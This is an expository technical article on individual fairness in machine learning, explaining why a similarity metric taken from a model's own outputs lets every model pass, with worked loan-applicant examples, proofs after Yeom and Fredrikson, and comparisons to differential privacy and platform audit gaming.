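# The degenerate-metric problem in individual fairness: why a similarity metric taken from a model's own outputs makes any model pass

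## What individual fairness requires and who supplies the metric

Individual fairness requires that a model treat similar people similarly. A model here is any automated procedure that takes in facts about a person and returns a decision or a score. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned this principle into a mathematical condition, and researchers still start from that condition when they ask whether a model for lending, hiring or medical care treats people fairly.

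Whether two people count as similar under this condition depends on a measure of the distance between them, which someone has to supply before anyone can test a model. The degenerate-metric problem is that some measures let every model pass, even one that discriminates openly, which makes the test worthless.

### Why equal averages were not enough

Statistical parity, a simpler standard that predates individual fairness, requires that two groups receive each outcome at the same rate. If a lender approves 40% of the applicants from one group, it must approve 40% from the other. An auditor can check this with only the outcomes and a list of who belongs to which group. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast and say that applied work has used individual fairness less because similarity between individuals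 is difficult to specify.

Dwork and colleagues objected that a firm can meet statistical parity and still treat people very unfairly. In their "self-fulfilling prophecy" example, a firm that wants to exclude a group deliberately selects unqualified members of it, in the numbers parity requires. Those people then do badly, and the firm uses their record to justify rejecting the whole group. A firm will produce the same bad record unintentionally if it chooses carefully among everyone else but at random within the group.

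Lecture notes by de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with statistical parity using an example of eight people. Each of two groups has two qualified and two unqualified members. The model classifies everyone correctly in one group and everyone incorrectly in the other, so half of each group receives the good outcome and parity holds exactly. The model rejects two qualified people, but this does not violate statistical parity. Ilvento (2019) observes in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* that someone who fares badly can learn from a group statistic only that somebody in another group also fares badly, or that somebody in their own group fares well. Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee for each individual, so they compared individuals with one another.

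### The condition

Let M be the model. It assigns each person x a set of probabilities, M(x), one for each possible outcome. M is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The similarity metric d, on the right, measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The output distance D, on the left, measures how different the model's outputs for those two people are. The condition requires D to be no larger than d for every pair of people.

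This is a Lipschitz condition, which requires the distance between two outputs to be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. Here the multiple is 1. Like many recent papers, *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) uses c · d(x, y) on the right, where c is a positive constant. This is equivalent because c · d is also a metric.

The condition requires close outcomes for people who are close together, but it allows any outcomes, including identical ones, for people who are far apart. A model that gives everybody the same probability therefore passes under any metric d. Rothblum and Yona (2018) also make this point in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, where the hard part is to be both fair and accurate. Dwork and colleagues therefore had the firm choose, among the models that satisfy the inequality, the one with the lowest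 loss as the firm defines it. A linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently) finds this model.

The usual choice for D is the statistical distance, also called total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome, and it lies between 0 and 1. If one user of a website has probabilities 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69 of seeing three advertisements, and another has 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69, the sum is 0.02 and the statistical distance is 0.01. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) notes that with only two outcomes, the distance is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of a yes.

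Dwork and colleagues also considered a choice of D based on ratios. This measure places approval chances of 2% and 1% far apart because one is twice the other, although the statistical distance between them is only 0.01.

The function d must be a pseudometric, though the fairness literature mostly just writes "metric". It is never negative, it gives the same value in both directions, it puts each person at distance zero from themselves, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going direct. Unlike a strict metric, it may also put two different people at distance zero. For example, two loan applicants who differ only in height are the same for the lender's purposes, and if d puts them at distance zero, the model must give them identical probabilities to meet the condition.

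Dwork and colleagues relax this further in a footnote by dropping the triangle inequality from the definition. They still use it in some theorems, including one that relates individual fairness to statistical parity through the distance between two groups under d.

### Four loan applicants

Suppose a lender may properly consider only an applicant's ability to repay, and someone has measured this ability reliably on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana scores 0.80, Ben 0.75, Cal 0.30 and Dee 0.35. Let the metric d be the absolute difference between two applicants' scores. Dwork and Ilvento use a metric of the same form for college admissions, where each student has a qualification between 0 and 1. Ana and Dee belong to one social group, Ben and Cal to another. The lender's model approves Ana with probability 0.90, Ben with 0.30, Cal with 0.30 and Dee with 0.80.

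| Pair | Distance between the people, d | Distance between the outputs, D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.05 | 0.60 | fails |
| Ana and Cal | 0.50 | 0.60 | fails |
| Ana and Dee | 0.45 | 0.10 | passes |
| Ben and Cal | 0.45 | 0.00 | passes |
| Ben and Dee | 0.40 | 0.50 | fails |
| Cal and Dee | 0.05 | 0.50 | fails |

Individual fairness requires every pair to pass, but four of the six fail. Each failing pair has one person from each group. Ana and Ben are nearly identical as borrowers, yet her chance of a loan is three times his. Dee has less than half of Ben's capacity but a much better chance of a loan.

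Ben and Cal pass even though Ben is by far the better risk and gets no benefit from it, because the condition limits differences in treatment but never requires them. An auditor would find Ben's grievance by comparing him with Ana or Dee, but would find nothing wrong by looking only within Ben's own group.

This lender also fails statistical parity, because the average approval probability is 0.85 in one group and 0.30 in the other. It could equalize the averages without becoming fairer by approving Ana and Cal with probability 0.90 and Ben and Dee with probability 0.10. Both averages would then be 0.50, but the lender would usually approve Cal, who will struggle to repay, and reject Ben. This is a small-scale example of the self-fulfilling prophecy. The new model still fails individual fairness, because Ana and Ben are only 0.05 apart under the metric but their approval probabilities differ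 by 0.80.

Many models satisfy the condition. One approves each applicant with a probability equal to their capacity, which puts every pair exactly at the limit. Another uses one minus the capacity, so Cal gets 0.70 and Ana 0.20. No sensible lender would use this second model, but it also passes because the gaps between people are the same size. Dwork and colleagues intended the metric to be neutral in this way. In their example, the same metric of creditworthiness could serve an advertiser seeking customers with good credit and another with a product for people with low credit. The metric determines who is similar to whom, and the firm chooses among the models that pass according to its own interests.

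An ordinary cutoff, however, fails. If the lender approves everyone with a capacity of 0.50 or more and refuses the rest, Ben and Dee receive outcomes at the maximum distance of 1, though they are only 0.40 apart as borrowers. A model that can only approve or refuse puts any two people it treats differently at that maximum distance, which is why the definition uses probabilities.

### Who supplies d

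Every result in the table depends on the metric d. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, conclude that the definition shifts responsibility for fairness from the model to the metric. If the metric uses race or sex, directly or through a proxy, a model can satisfy the condition and still discriminate.

Dwork and colleagues called justifying access to the metric d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They assumed that d would be specific to the task, since two people may be alike as borrowers but unlike as patients. In their view, it should express the ground truth about who is similar to whom or, failing that, the best approximation on which society can agree. It should also be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They expected it typically to come from outside, either imposed by a regulator or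 proposed by a civil rights organisation.

That last assumption fits how they divided the work. Their motivating case was an advertising network that tracked website visitors and sorted them into 66 market segments, which a credit card company then used to decide what card to offer. They treated the network as a trusted holder of the data and the card company as a vendor whom nobody needs to trust. The vendor states its preferences as losses attached to different outcomes, and the metric limits how far those preferences can be satisfied. Hardt's slides for a talk also called *Fairness through Awareness* describe the vendor as unknown, untrusted and impossible to audit. The guarantee protects against such a vendor only to the extent that the vendor cannot influence d.

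But publicity, ground truth and an outside source are assumptions about institutions. They are not part of the inequality, and the mathematics works without them. Dwork and colleagues describe their machinery as "agnostic as to the 'correctness' of the metric". They had a respectable use in mind, deliberately adjusting a metric, much as some admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. But because the method accepts any d, it also accepts one chosen for a bad purpose.

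The point matters more because they proposed using the condition not only to build fair models but also to certify that a finished model is fair or detect that it is not. The metric for such a check can use data that the model never had. A certificate here is a proof or an audit result stating that a model is individually fair under a named metric. The lender with the four applicants would not get one if d is the difference in repayment capacity.

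It has been hard to find an outside source for the metric. In 2018 Dwork and Ilvento described the need for a task-specific metric as the main practical barrier to adopting individual fairness, and in 2019 Ilvento wrote that this need had prevented its use in practice. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, researchers have since explored several ways of learning similarity, but individual fairness remains underrepresented in real deployments.

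Ilvento proposed getting the metric from a "human fairness arbiter", a person who is free of explicit bias and knows the field. The arbiter doesn't need to write down a formula. They mostly answer questions of the form "is a closer to b or to c?", which people find fairly easy, and only occasionally give a distance as a number. The method then works out everyone's distance from one reference person and uses the difference between two people's distances as the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, the result may understate the true distance but, apart from a small rounding error, cannot overstate it. Ilvento chose this deliberately, because a distance that is too small only makes the fairness condition harder to satisfy, while one that is too large lets through models that should fail.

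This works only if the arbiter is honest, which Ilvento assumes. Other work is less definite about who supplies the metric. Rothblum and Yona mention an external regulator as a natural source. Zhao and Ng stress that the principle becomes operational only once someone has specified whom to compare with whom, and they say later work has looked for this in human judgements, data and learned representations. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on predicting the time until an event such as death or relapse, calls both d and D "user-specified" and warns that different people's evaluations of similarity may introduce bias. In his slides, Hardt lists metrics among the open problems and asks "who will define them?"

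For the four applicants, the lender is the most likely to supply the metric. It holds the data, employs people who can write a distance function, and wants the certificate. Its model failed on four pairs because someone else had defined d as the difference in repayment capacity. The result could be different if the lender chose d.

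## The proof that a metric copied from the outputs passes every model

Suppose the lender supplies d in the easiest way available to it. For every pair of applicants, it measures how far apart the model's two outputs are and submits that number as the distance between the two people. Call the model h, as Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, do. The induced metric of h is

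d_h(x, y) = D(h(x), h(y)).

Under this metric, two people differ exactly as much as the model's treatment of them differs.

### Why the induced metric counts as a metric

An auditor might hope to reject d_h on formal grounds, but it has every property that the definition asks for, because D has them. D is never negative, so d_h isn't either. D gives the same value in both directions, and the distance from h(x) to itself is zero. For the triangle inequality, take three people x, y and z. Their outputs are three points in the space where D measures distance, so

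D(h(x), h(z)) ≤ D(h(x), h(y)) + D(h(y), h(z)).

Rewriting each term using d_h gives d_h(x, z) ≤ d_h(x, y) + d_h(y, z). This step requires D to be a metric. Dwork and colleagues note that both of their choices for D, the statistical distance and the ratio-based measure, are metrics.

d_h usually lacks the extra property of a strict metric, that only identical people are at distance zero. It puts any two people with the same output at distance zero, so it is strict only if h gives everybody a different output. A model with only two possible outputs cannot do this for more than two people. Yeom and Fredrikson discuss a hiring model of this type, with D equal to 1 when two outputs differ and 0 when they agree. Its induced metric sorts the applicants into two clusters, the hired and the rejected, with distance 0 between people in the same cluster and 1 between people in different clusters.

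The auditor has no reason to object to these zeros, since individual fairness needs only a pseudometric. A rule against them would also forbid a harmless distance of zero between two borrowers who differ only in height. The lender could get around such a rule by adding 0.001 to the distance between every pair of different people. The result is a strict metric, and h passes under it with 0.001 to spare.

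### Why h passes

For every pair of people x and y,

D(h(x), h(y)) = d_h(x, y) ≤ d_h(x, y).

The equality is the definition of d_h, and the inequality holds because every number is at most itself. So h is individually fair under d_h, and every pair meets the limit exactly. The proof uses no fact about h, such as its training data or whom it favours, so it applies to every model.

*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) argues that a failure of individual fairness should always leave finite evidence, meaning a small set of people whose treatment demonstrates the violation. For the condition of Dwork and colleagues, two people are enough, such as a rejected applicant and a similar one who got in. Under d_h, someone with a complaint can never find such a pair, because the metric declares any two people dissimilar to the extent that the model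 treated them differently.

Making the condition stricter does not help either. Ben and Cal passed the first test because the condition never requires a difference in treatment. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) states the reverse condition, D(h(x), h(y)) ≥ d(x, y), which requires dissimilar people to get dissimilar treatment, and considers it as well motivated as the original. Imposing both conditions requires D and d to be equal on every pair. Almost every model would fail this test under a metric from outside, but every model passes it under d_h, since D and d_h are equal by definition.

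### The smallest metric that a model can pass

Yeom and Fredrikson proposed d_h to give people a metric to discuss, not as a way to get models certified as fair. They thought that people who cannot write down a similarity metric from scratch may still be able to judge whether a given one is reasonable. They therefore reversed the definition, starting from a finished model and looking for a metric under which it is fair.

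Any model has many such metrics. If h passes under d, and d′ is at least as large as d on every pair, then h also passes under d′, because

D(h(x), h(y)) ≤ d(x, y) ≤ d′(x, y).

A very large metric reveals little about the model, since it allows the model's outputs to vary more than they do. Yeom and Fredrikson wanted the tightest bound, so they defined a minimal metric. Within some set of metrics, d is minimal for h if h is fair under d but not under any other metric in the set that is nowhere larger than d.

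By their Theorem 1, d_h is the only minimal metric for h in the set of all metrics. The proof has three steps.

1. The induced metric is a metric, and h is fair under it, as shown above.
2. Nothing smaller will do. Suppose d′ is nowhere larger than d_h but differs from it. Then on at least one pair d′(x, y) < d_h(x, y) = D(h(x), h(y)). The output distance for that pair exceeds the distance between the people, so h fails under d′. This makes d_h minimal.
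3. No other metric is minimal. Take any metric d′ other than d_h under which h is fair. It cannot be smaller than d_h on any pair, since h would fail on that pair. So d′ is at least as large as d_h everywhere. But then d_h is a different metric, nowhere larger than d′, under which h is fair, and this is exactly what a minimal metric rules out.

The third step proves more than uniqueness. A minimal metric could in principle be one that merely has nothing beneath it, while other passing metrics lie off to the side, larger on some pairs and smaller on others. The proof excludes this: every metric under which h passes lies on or above d_h. In symbols,

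h is fair under d if and only if d(x, y) ≥ d_h(x, y) for every pair.

An audit for individual fairness therefore compares two metrics. The first, d_h, comes from the model and measures how differently it treats people. The second, d, is meant to come from outside the model and measure how differently the model is allowed to treat them. If an auditor sets d equal to d_h, the audit compares d_h with itself, so any model passes.

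Yeom and Fredrikson note that this minimal metric "is defined directly in terms of the model in question". They saw this as a practical drawback, since a metric as complicated as the model does little to explain it. They used a simpler family of weighted metrics for the rest of the paper.

### Passing under one metric and then another

The rule that a pass carries over to any larger metric also appears, in different terms, in work on decision trees. In *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021) replace the metric with a list of pairs that count as similar, such as all pairs whose distance is below some threshold. Their classifier is fair if it gives both members of every listed pair the same result. They point out that a fair classifier stays fair when pairs are removed from the list, and that longer lists make verification and training harder. A larger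 metric moves pairs past the threshold and off the list, which makes the test easier to pass.

This rule has a legitimate use when someone has to estimate the metric. If the estimated distances are never larger than the true ones, as is the case for Ilvento's apart from rounding, a model that passes under the estimates also passes under the true distances. If some estimates could be too large, there is no such guarantee, and researchers have to check whether the model still passes. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which the researchers trained classifiers to be fair under a metric they had estimated and then tested them under the true one. Their measure of unfairness, which should not be much above 1 for a fair model, was close to 1 under both metrics.

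Under the same rule, a lender who can alter the metric can make a failing model pass by increasing the distances enough.

### The four applicants again

As before, the lender's model approves Ana with probability 0.90, Ben and Cal with 0.30, and Dee with 0.80. The table compares the model's induced metric with the one based on capacity to repay.

| Pair | Capacity metric d | Induced metric d_h | Output distance D | Result under d | Result under d_h |
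|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | fails | passes |
| Ana and Cal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | fails | passes |
| Ana and Dee | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | passes | passes |
| Ben and Cal | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | passes | passes |
| Ben and Dee | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | fails | passes |
| Cal and Dee | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | fails | passes |

The columns for d_h and D are identical. The pairs that fail under d are exactly those for which d is smaller than d_h, as the equivalence requires.

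The model and the applicants haven't changed, but all six pairs now pass. Ana and Ben, who are nearly identical borrowers, are now 0.60 apart, as far apart as any two people in the table. Ben and Cal, whose capacities are 0.75 and 0.30, count as identical. If Ben complains that Ana got far better treatment, the lender can reply that she is a very different applicant, but its only evidence is that it treated her differently.

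Instead of replacing the whole metric, the lender could keep the capacity metric on the two pairs that already pass and raise only the four distances that fail, by taking the larger of d and d_h on each pair. The larger of two metrics is always a metric, and this one is at least d_h on every pair, so h passes. Ben and Cal would be 0.45 apart again, which looks more sensible, but the four distances that decide the result would still come from the model's outputs.

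### Random scores and open discrimination

The model can be replaced with one that gives each applicant a random probability of approval. If the draw gives Ana 0.12, Ben 0.88, Cal 0.47 and Dee 0.71, the random model fails under the capacity metric for Ana and Ben, Ana and Dee, and Cal and Dee. Its own induced metric puts those three pairs 0.76, 0.59 and 0.24 apart, and all six pairs pass. A different draw would induce a different metric and pass under that one.

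The example works only if the lender draws each person's number once and keeps it. If the lender drew a fresh number for each application, everyone would have the same chance of a loan before the draw, and a model that treats everyone the same passes under any metric.

Useless scores can pass a fairness test because, as Ranzato and colleagues observe, this kind of fairness does not depend on whether the classifier's answers are correct. A metric from outside the model still limits how far the scores of two similar people can diverge, but the induced metric removes this limit.

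A model that discriminates openly passes in the same way. Suppose the lender approves Ana and Dee with probability 0.90 because they belong to one group, and Ben and Cal with probability 0.10 because they belong to another. The induced metric is then 0 between members of the same group and 0.80 between members of different groups. It measures only group membership, and under it the lender treats similar people similarly.

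### A metric for each model, or one metric for all of them

Two claims about metrics sound alike and differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- For every model, there is some metric under which it passes.
- There is some metric under which every model passes.

The proof about d_h shows that every model passes under some metric, but that metric changes when the model changes. The proof does not show that there is a single metric under which all models pass. Such metrics do exist, for example the discrete metric, as Räz (2023) proves in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, but they need a separate argument and have a different fault.

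d_h can be a hard test for any model other than h. For example, a competitor who approves each applicant with a probability equal to their capacity (Ana 0.80, Ben 0.75, Cal 0.30, Dee 0.35) fails under the lender's induced metric from the table. The competitor's outputs for Ana and Dee differ by 0.45, but the metric allows a difference of only 0.10. Its outputs for Ben and Cal also differ by 0.45, and the metric allows no difference. The lender passes under the same metric, even though it gives Ana three times Ben's chance of a loan.

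The induced metric is the strictest possible when h gives everyone the same probability. It is then zero everywhere, and Räz notes that only constant models pass under it, as long as D assigns a nonzero distance to different outputs. Since h is itself constant, it still passes.

A model passes under d_h exactly when its scores can be obtained from h's by an adjustment that never increases the distance between two scores. Lowering every score by the same amount is one such adjustment, and reversing the scale is another. Räz shows that a model that is fair under some metric stays fair after any such adjustment, so every adjusted version of h passes because h does. No other model passes, because a passing model must give two people the same output whenever h does. Its outputs are therefore a function of h's outputs, and this function can never push two outputs further apart. For the lender's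 metric, one passing model reverses who benefits by giving Ana 0.10, Ben and Cal 0.70, and Dee 0.20.

By itself, then, d_h is an ordinary metric that some models pass and others fail. The test becomes degenerate because the rule takes d from whichever model is being tested. To certify the competitor, the auditor discards the first lender's metric, computes a new one from the competitor's outputs, and passes the competitor too. Every model passes under this rule, even though many models would fail under almost every metric it produces.

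### When the match is a coincidence

If the fault lies in the rule, it should disappear when the same numbers come from another source. Suppose a regulator sets d equal to the difference between two applicants' capacities to repay, without looking at any lender's model. The competitor's model approves each applicant with a probability equal to their capacity, so its induced metric, d_h, is the same difference, and d = d_h for every pair. An auditor who saw only the values of d and d_h could not distinguish this case from one in which a lender had copied d from its own outputs.

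But the regulator's test is not circular, because its metric d would have stayed the same if the model had been different, whereas a metric obtained by the rule would have changed with the model. The competitor could have failed the regulator's test, and the first lender, judged by the same metric, does fail on four of the six pairs.

It also doesn't matter whether the metric or the model came first. A lender can build a model that uses all the variation a published metric allows, and the certificate still rests on a comparison with a metric that is independent of the model. A regulator can also write the metric years after the model went into use, as long as it doesn't derive the distances from the model's decisions. Checking for circularity therefore requires knowing how someone arrived at d, which can't be determined from the values of d and D.

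Such coincidences are more likely than they may seem, because quite different models can share an induced metric. The model that approves people with probability one minus their capacity has the same d_h as the competitor's model, so it would match the regulator's metric just as closely.

Eva considers a proposal to let a second predictive algorithm, h*, determine which people are similar. If the metric is the distance between the outputs of h*, then h passes exactly when it never treats two people more differently than h* does. Unlike with a metric taken from its own outputs, h can fail this test. But Eva asks what ensures that h* is fair. Applying individual fairness to h* requires another metric, which starts a regress, unless h* is judged by its own induced metric, in which case it passes automatically. One could impose some other fairness condition on h*, but Eva objects that it would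 then be odd to exempt h* from individual fairness, which is supposed to bind all predictive algorithms. With no condition on h*, the lender's certificate depends on an algorithm that nobody has checked. If h* gives Ana and Dee the same advantage over Ben and Cal as h does, the lender passes.

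## What the certificate fails to show, and what the induced metric can reveal

If a lender takes the metric from its model's own outputs, the certificate gives a regulator no reason to trust the lender more, because a lender who discriminates would get the same certificate.

### Why the pass is not evidence

Let "fair" mean fair under the metric that ought to apply to loans, whatever that is. Bayes' theorem determines how far a piece of evidence should shift belief between two hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) states it for evidence in court in the form

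posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior and posterior odds are the ratios of the two hypotheses' probabilities before and after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose the regulator believes three in four lenders' models are fair, which makes the prior odds 3 to 1. A reasonably good test might pass 90% of fair models and 10% of unfair ones. Its likelihood ratio is 9, so a pass raises the odds to 27 to 1. If the test takes d from the model being tested, fair and unfair models both pass with probability 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

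The encyclopedia gives a real case with the same ratio. A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction. The boys' deaths alone were not evidence for murder over natural causes, since they would have been dead either way.

Fenton, Berger and colleagues (2014) warn in *When 'neutral' evidence still has probative value* that a likelihood ratio of 1 makes evidence neutral only for certain pairs of hypotheses. This does not help the lender, because a pass has probability 1 under every hypothesis about the model and so leaves the probability of each unchanged.

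The argument doesn't depend on prior probabilities, which many statisticians avoid. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Mayo counts a claim as well tested only if it passed a test that would probably have found flaws had there been any. A test under d_h cannot find flaws, so passing it doesn't make the claim of fairness well tested.

Tests under a fixed metric do find flaws. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes an attempt by other researchers to verify that 25 classifiers give the same result to people who differ only in sensitive attributes. The researchers proved 19 classifiers unfair and could not settle the other 6. All 25 would pass under their own induced metrics.

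Even a somewhat inaccurate metric can be informative if it is independent of the model. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) describes simulations in which two people who differed only in one particular feature were at distance zero, so a fair classifier had to give that feature no weight. The test rejected classifiers whose weight on it exceeded roughly 1.5. With a slightly wrong metric, the test also rejected classifiers with a large weight on a second, harmless feature, but it still classified zero weight on the first as fair.

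A certificate based on d_h could still reasonably lower a regulator's confidence in the model, because a lender whose model passes under an independent metric would probably submit that result instead. The regulator would be inferring this from how lenders behave, not from the pass itself.

### What "certified individually fair" leaves out

Suppose Ben gets a 30% chance of a loan while the nearly identical Ana gets 90%, and he then reads that his lender is "certified individually fair". He will probably conclude that the lender treats borrowers like him about as well as it treated him. This is true under d_h, but only because d_h defines borrowers "like him" as those who were treated as he was. He may also assume that somebody outside the lender decided who counts as similar, or that the lender could have failed the test. Both assumptions are wrong here. He also can't infer that the lender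 ignores group membership, since a lender that openly discriminates can get a certificate with the same wording.

As Ilvento puts it, the value of the assurance depends on how faithfully the metric represents society's best understanding of similarity for the task. Ben cannot judge this without knowing which metric was used.

The phrase "certified individual fairness" is ambiguous even when everyone is honest. Zhang and Sun use it for a guarantee that changing only a person's sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, never changes the outcome. This is equivalent to a metric that sets the distance to 0 between people who differ only in those attributes and to the maximum of 1 between any others. A lender that ignores race but relies heavily on postcode could earn this certificate and still treat Ana and Ben very differently if they live in different districts. The same lender would fail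 under the metric based on capacity to repay.

Claims about privacy have a similar weakness. Differential privacy is a method of adding randomness to an analysis so that including any one person's data changes the probability of each result by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1, about 148 when ε is 5, and more than three million when ε is 15, yet a system with any of these values is "differentially private". In *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) warned that a poor implementation gives "privacy mostly in name". They interviewed practitioners, found no consensus on how to choose ε, and proposed a public registry where organisations would disclose their choices. The OpenDP community now runs one, which Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*.

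A fairness certificate depends on its similarity metric, just as a differential privacy claim depends on ε. But ε is a single number, while the metric assigns a distance to every pair of people, so readers may not understand the metric even if it is published.

### Certification conditions that anyone can meet

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, deal with a related problem in safety audits of online platforms. Their auditor gives each piece of recommended content a score between 0 and 1 and accepts a platform if its average score, M, is at most a limit τ. They define a score as certifying if it puts a ceiling on H, the share of recommendations that are harmful:

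H ≤ γM + β,

where γ and β are constants and the inequality must hold whatever the platform recommends.

They call this definition "permissive on its own". The share H cannot exceed 1, so with β = 1 any nonnegative score satisfies the inequality, including one unrelated to harm.

Burnat and Davidson therefore add two requirements. First, the auditor must publish a minimum score for each class of equivalent content before observing what the platform does, and every harmful item must score at least the minimum for its class. If the minimums for harmful classes are all at least ε (not the ε of differential privacy), then the harmful share of an accepted platform's recommendations is at most τ/ε + β. Second, this bound must be below 1, because a bound of 1 or more would allow every recommendation to be harmful.

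In their worked example, τ is 0.20 and β is 0. One scoring method rates each version of a post separately. A platform can then replace a harmful post with a reworded version that scores only 0.10, so ε is at most 0.10 and the ceiling is 2.0. Another method gives every version the highest score among its equivalents, which raises ε to 0.85 and lowers the ceiling to 0.235. When they simulated a platform that pursued its own benefit within the limit, it passed under the first method while recommending only harmful content. Under the second method, 7.4% of the content it recommended was harmful.

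The usefulness requirement needs a slight change to rule out the induced metric. Some model will usually fail under d_h, as the lender's competitor did, so an auditor who asked only whether any model could fail would usually accept the metric. The auditor needs to ask whether the model under test could have failed, given how the metric was chosen. Publishing the metric in advance helps answer this only if its author did not already have the model's outputs.

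Empty passes also happen by accident. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines 113 clauses, each meant to deny certain requests for access to a computer system. A clause passes a soundness check if it blocks no request that the policy allows. Twelve clauses passed because they blocked no request at all. One of these restricted registered private receivers, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. The remedy was to also check that each clause covers at least one request.

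### Judging the metric instead of the model

We can learn a great deal about a model from d_h, but nothing from the fact that the model passes under it. Yeom and Fredrikson keep the model fixed, compute a metric under which it is fair, and ask people whether that metric suits the task.

They illustrate this with a model that either hires or rejects each applicant. If the model is fair under a metric that puts any two applicants who differ only in race at distance zero, it must give both the same decision, so it does not use race directly. The induced metric shows whether the model uses race directly. If even one such pair is at distance 1, changing an applicant's race changed the decision.

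Unlike the pass, this check gives evidence of whether a model uses race directly. A model that does and one that doesn't will both pass, but only the second puts every pair that differs only in race at distance zero. The check cannot detect a proxy, however, because a model that never sees race but rejects everyone from certain postcodes also puts all these pairs at distance zero.

Reading the whole of d_h is a different matter. Four applicants form six pairs, but a million applicants form almost 500 billion. The simpler metrics that Yeom and Fredrikson used instead, called weighted L^p metrics, have the form

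d(x, y) = (w₁|x₁ − y₁|^p + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|^p)^(1/p).

Here x₁ to xₙ are one person's features, such as income or age, y₁ to yₙ are another's, and p is at least 1. Each feature has a weight w of zero or more. With p = 1, the distance is the weighted sum of the absolute differences between the two people's features. With p = 2 and equal weights, it is proportional to ordinary straight-line distance. In both cases, a reader has one weight per feature to judge.

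### A postcode in a linear model

For linear regression, which adds up the features after multiplying each by a coefficient, Theorem 2 of Yeom and Fredrikson identifies the tightest such metric. With D equal to the absolute difference between two outputs, the only minimal metric among all weighted L^p metrics is the one with p = 1 and each weight equal to the absolute value of the feature's coefficient. If the coefficients are β₁ to βₙ, then

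D(h(x), h(y)) = |β₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + βₙ(xₙ − yₙ)| ≤ |β₁||x₁ − y₁| + … + |βₙ||xₙ − yₙ|.

The right-hand side is the proposed metric, so h is fair under it. No smaller weighted metric works. For any pair x and y, we can change y so that every feature difference moves the output in the same direction but keeps its size. Weighted metrics depend only on those sizes, so they assign the new pair the same distance as the original. But the terms no longer cancel, so the output distance now equals the right-hand side. Any weighted metric that was smaller than the proposed one for the original pair is now smaller than the output distance, and h fails under it. This step assumes that all combinations of features are possible, which may not hold in a real population.

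Suppose the lender approves each applicant with probability

0.10 + 0.50 × capacity + 0.40 × postcode,

where postcode is 1 in the districts it favours and 0 elsewhere. By Theorem 2, the minimal weighted metric is

0.50 × (difference in capacity) + 0.40 × (difference in postcode).

The induced metric shows how much weight the model puts on postcode. Two people with the same capacity are 0.40 apart if only one of them lives in a favoured district. Two people in the same district would have to differ in capacity by 0.80 to be that far apart, which is more than the 0.50 gap between Ana (0.80) and Cal (0.30). A regulator who thinks postcode should not matter to a loan can object to this metric without seeing any decisions.

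The simpler weighted metric is less exact than d_h. Suppose Ana and Dee live in favoured districts and Ben and Cal live elsewhere. Ben then gets 0.475 and Dee 0.675, a difference of only 0.20, because his greater capacity partly offsets the advantage of her postcode. The weighted metric adds the two effects and puts them 0.60 apart, so a different model could score Ben and Dee three times as far apart as this one does and still pass.

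The weights also leave out some facts that a regulator would want. Because they are absolute values, they show that postcode matters but not which districts benefit. A weight also depends on the feature's units, so measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes its weight a thousand times larger. The weights don't show whether postcode is a proxy for race, so the regulator has to learn that from another source.

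### Changing the model to fit a metric

Yeom and Fredrikson have no comparable theorem for neural networks, whose outputs can change abruptly between similar people. Instead, they choose a weighted metric first and then alter the network to satisfy it. Their method, randomized smoothing, comes from work on protecting classifiers against small input changes designed to cause errors.

To score a person, the smoothed model makes many copies of that person's features, adds random noise to each copy and runs the original network on all of them. If the network outputs yes for 70% of the copies, the smoothed model outputs 0.70. The noisy copies of two similar people largely overlap, so their outputs must be close. The metric's weights determine how much noise each feature gets. With Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise and p = 2, a feature with weight 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.40,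 and a feature with weight 4 gets half that. A feature with a very small weight gets so much noise that the network can hardly use it.

The guarantee covers any original model. With Laplace noise, the outputs for two people at distance d provably differ by at most tanh(d), which never exceeds d. At a distance of 0.50, for example, the limit is about 0.46.

Smoothing can therefore give any model a certificate, but it differs from the degenerate case because it changes the model's outputs to fit a fixed metric. With an induced metric, the outputs stay the same and the distances are chosen to fit them. A lender who smooths a discriminating model under a metric that gives little weight to group membership has to remove most of the discrimination.

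*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that too little noise gives a weak certificate, while too much destroys the information the classifier needs to tell cases apart. Yeom and Fredrikson note that in the extreme case the model becomes constant and therefore useless for classification.

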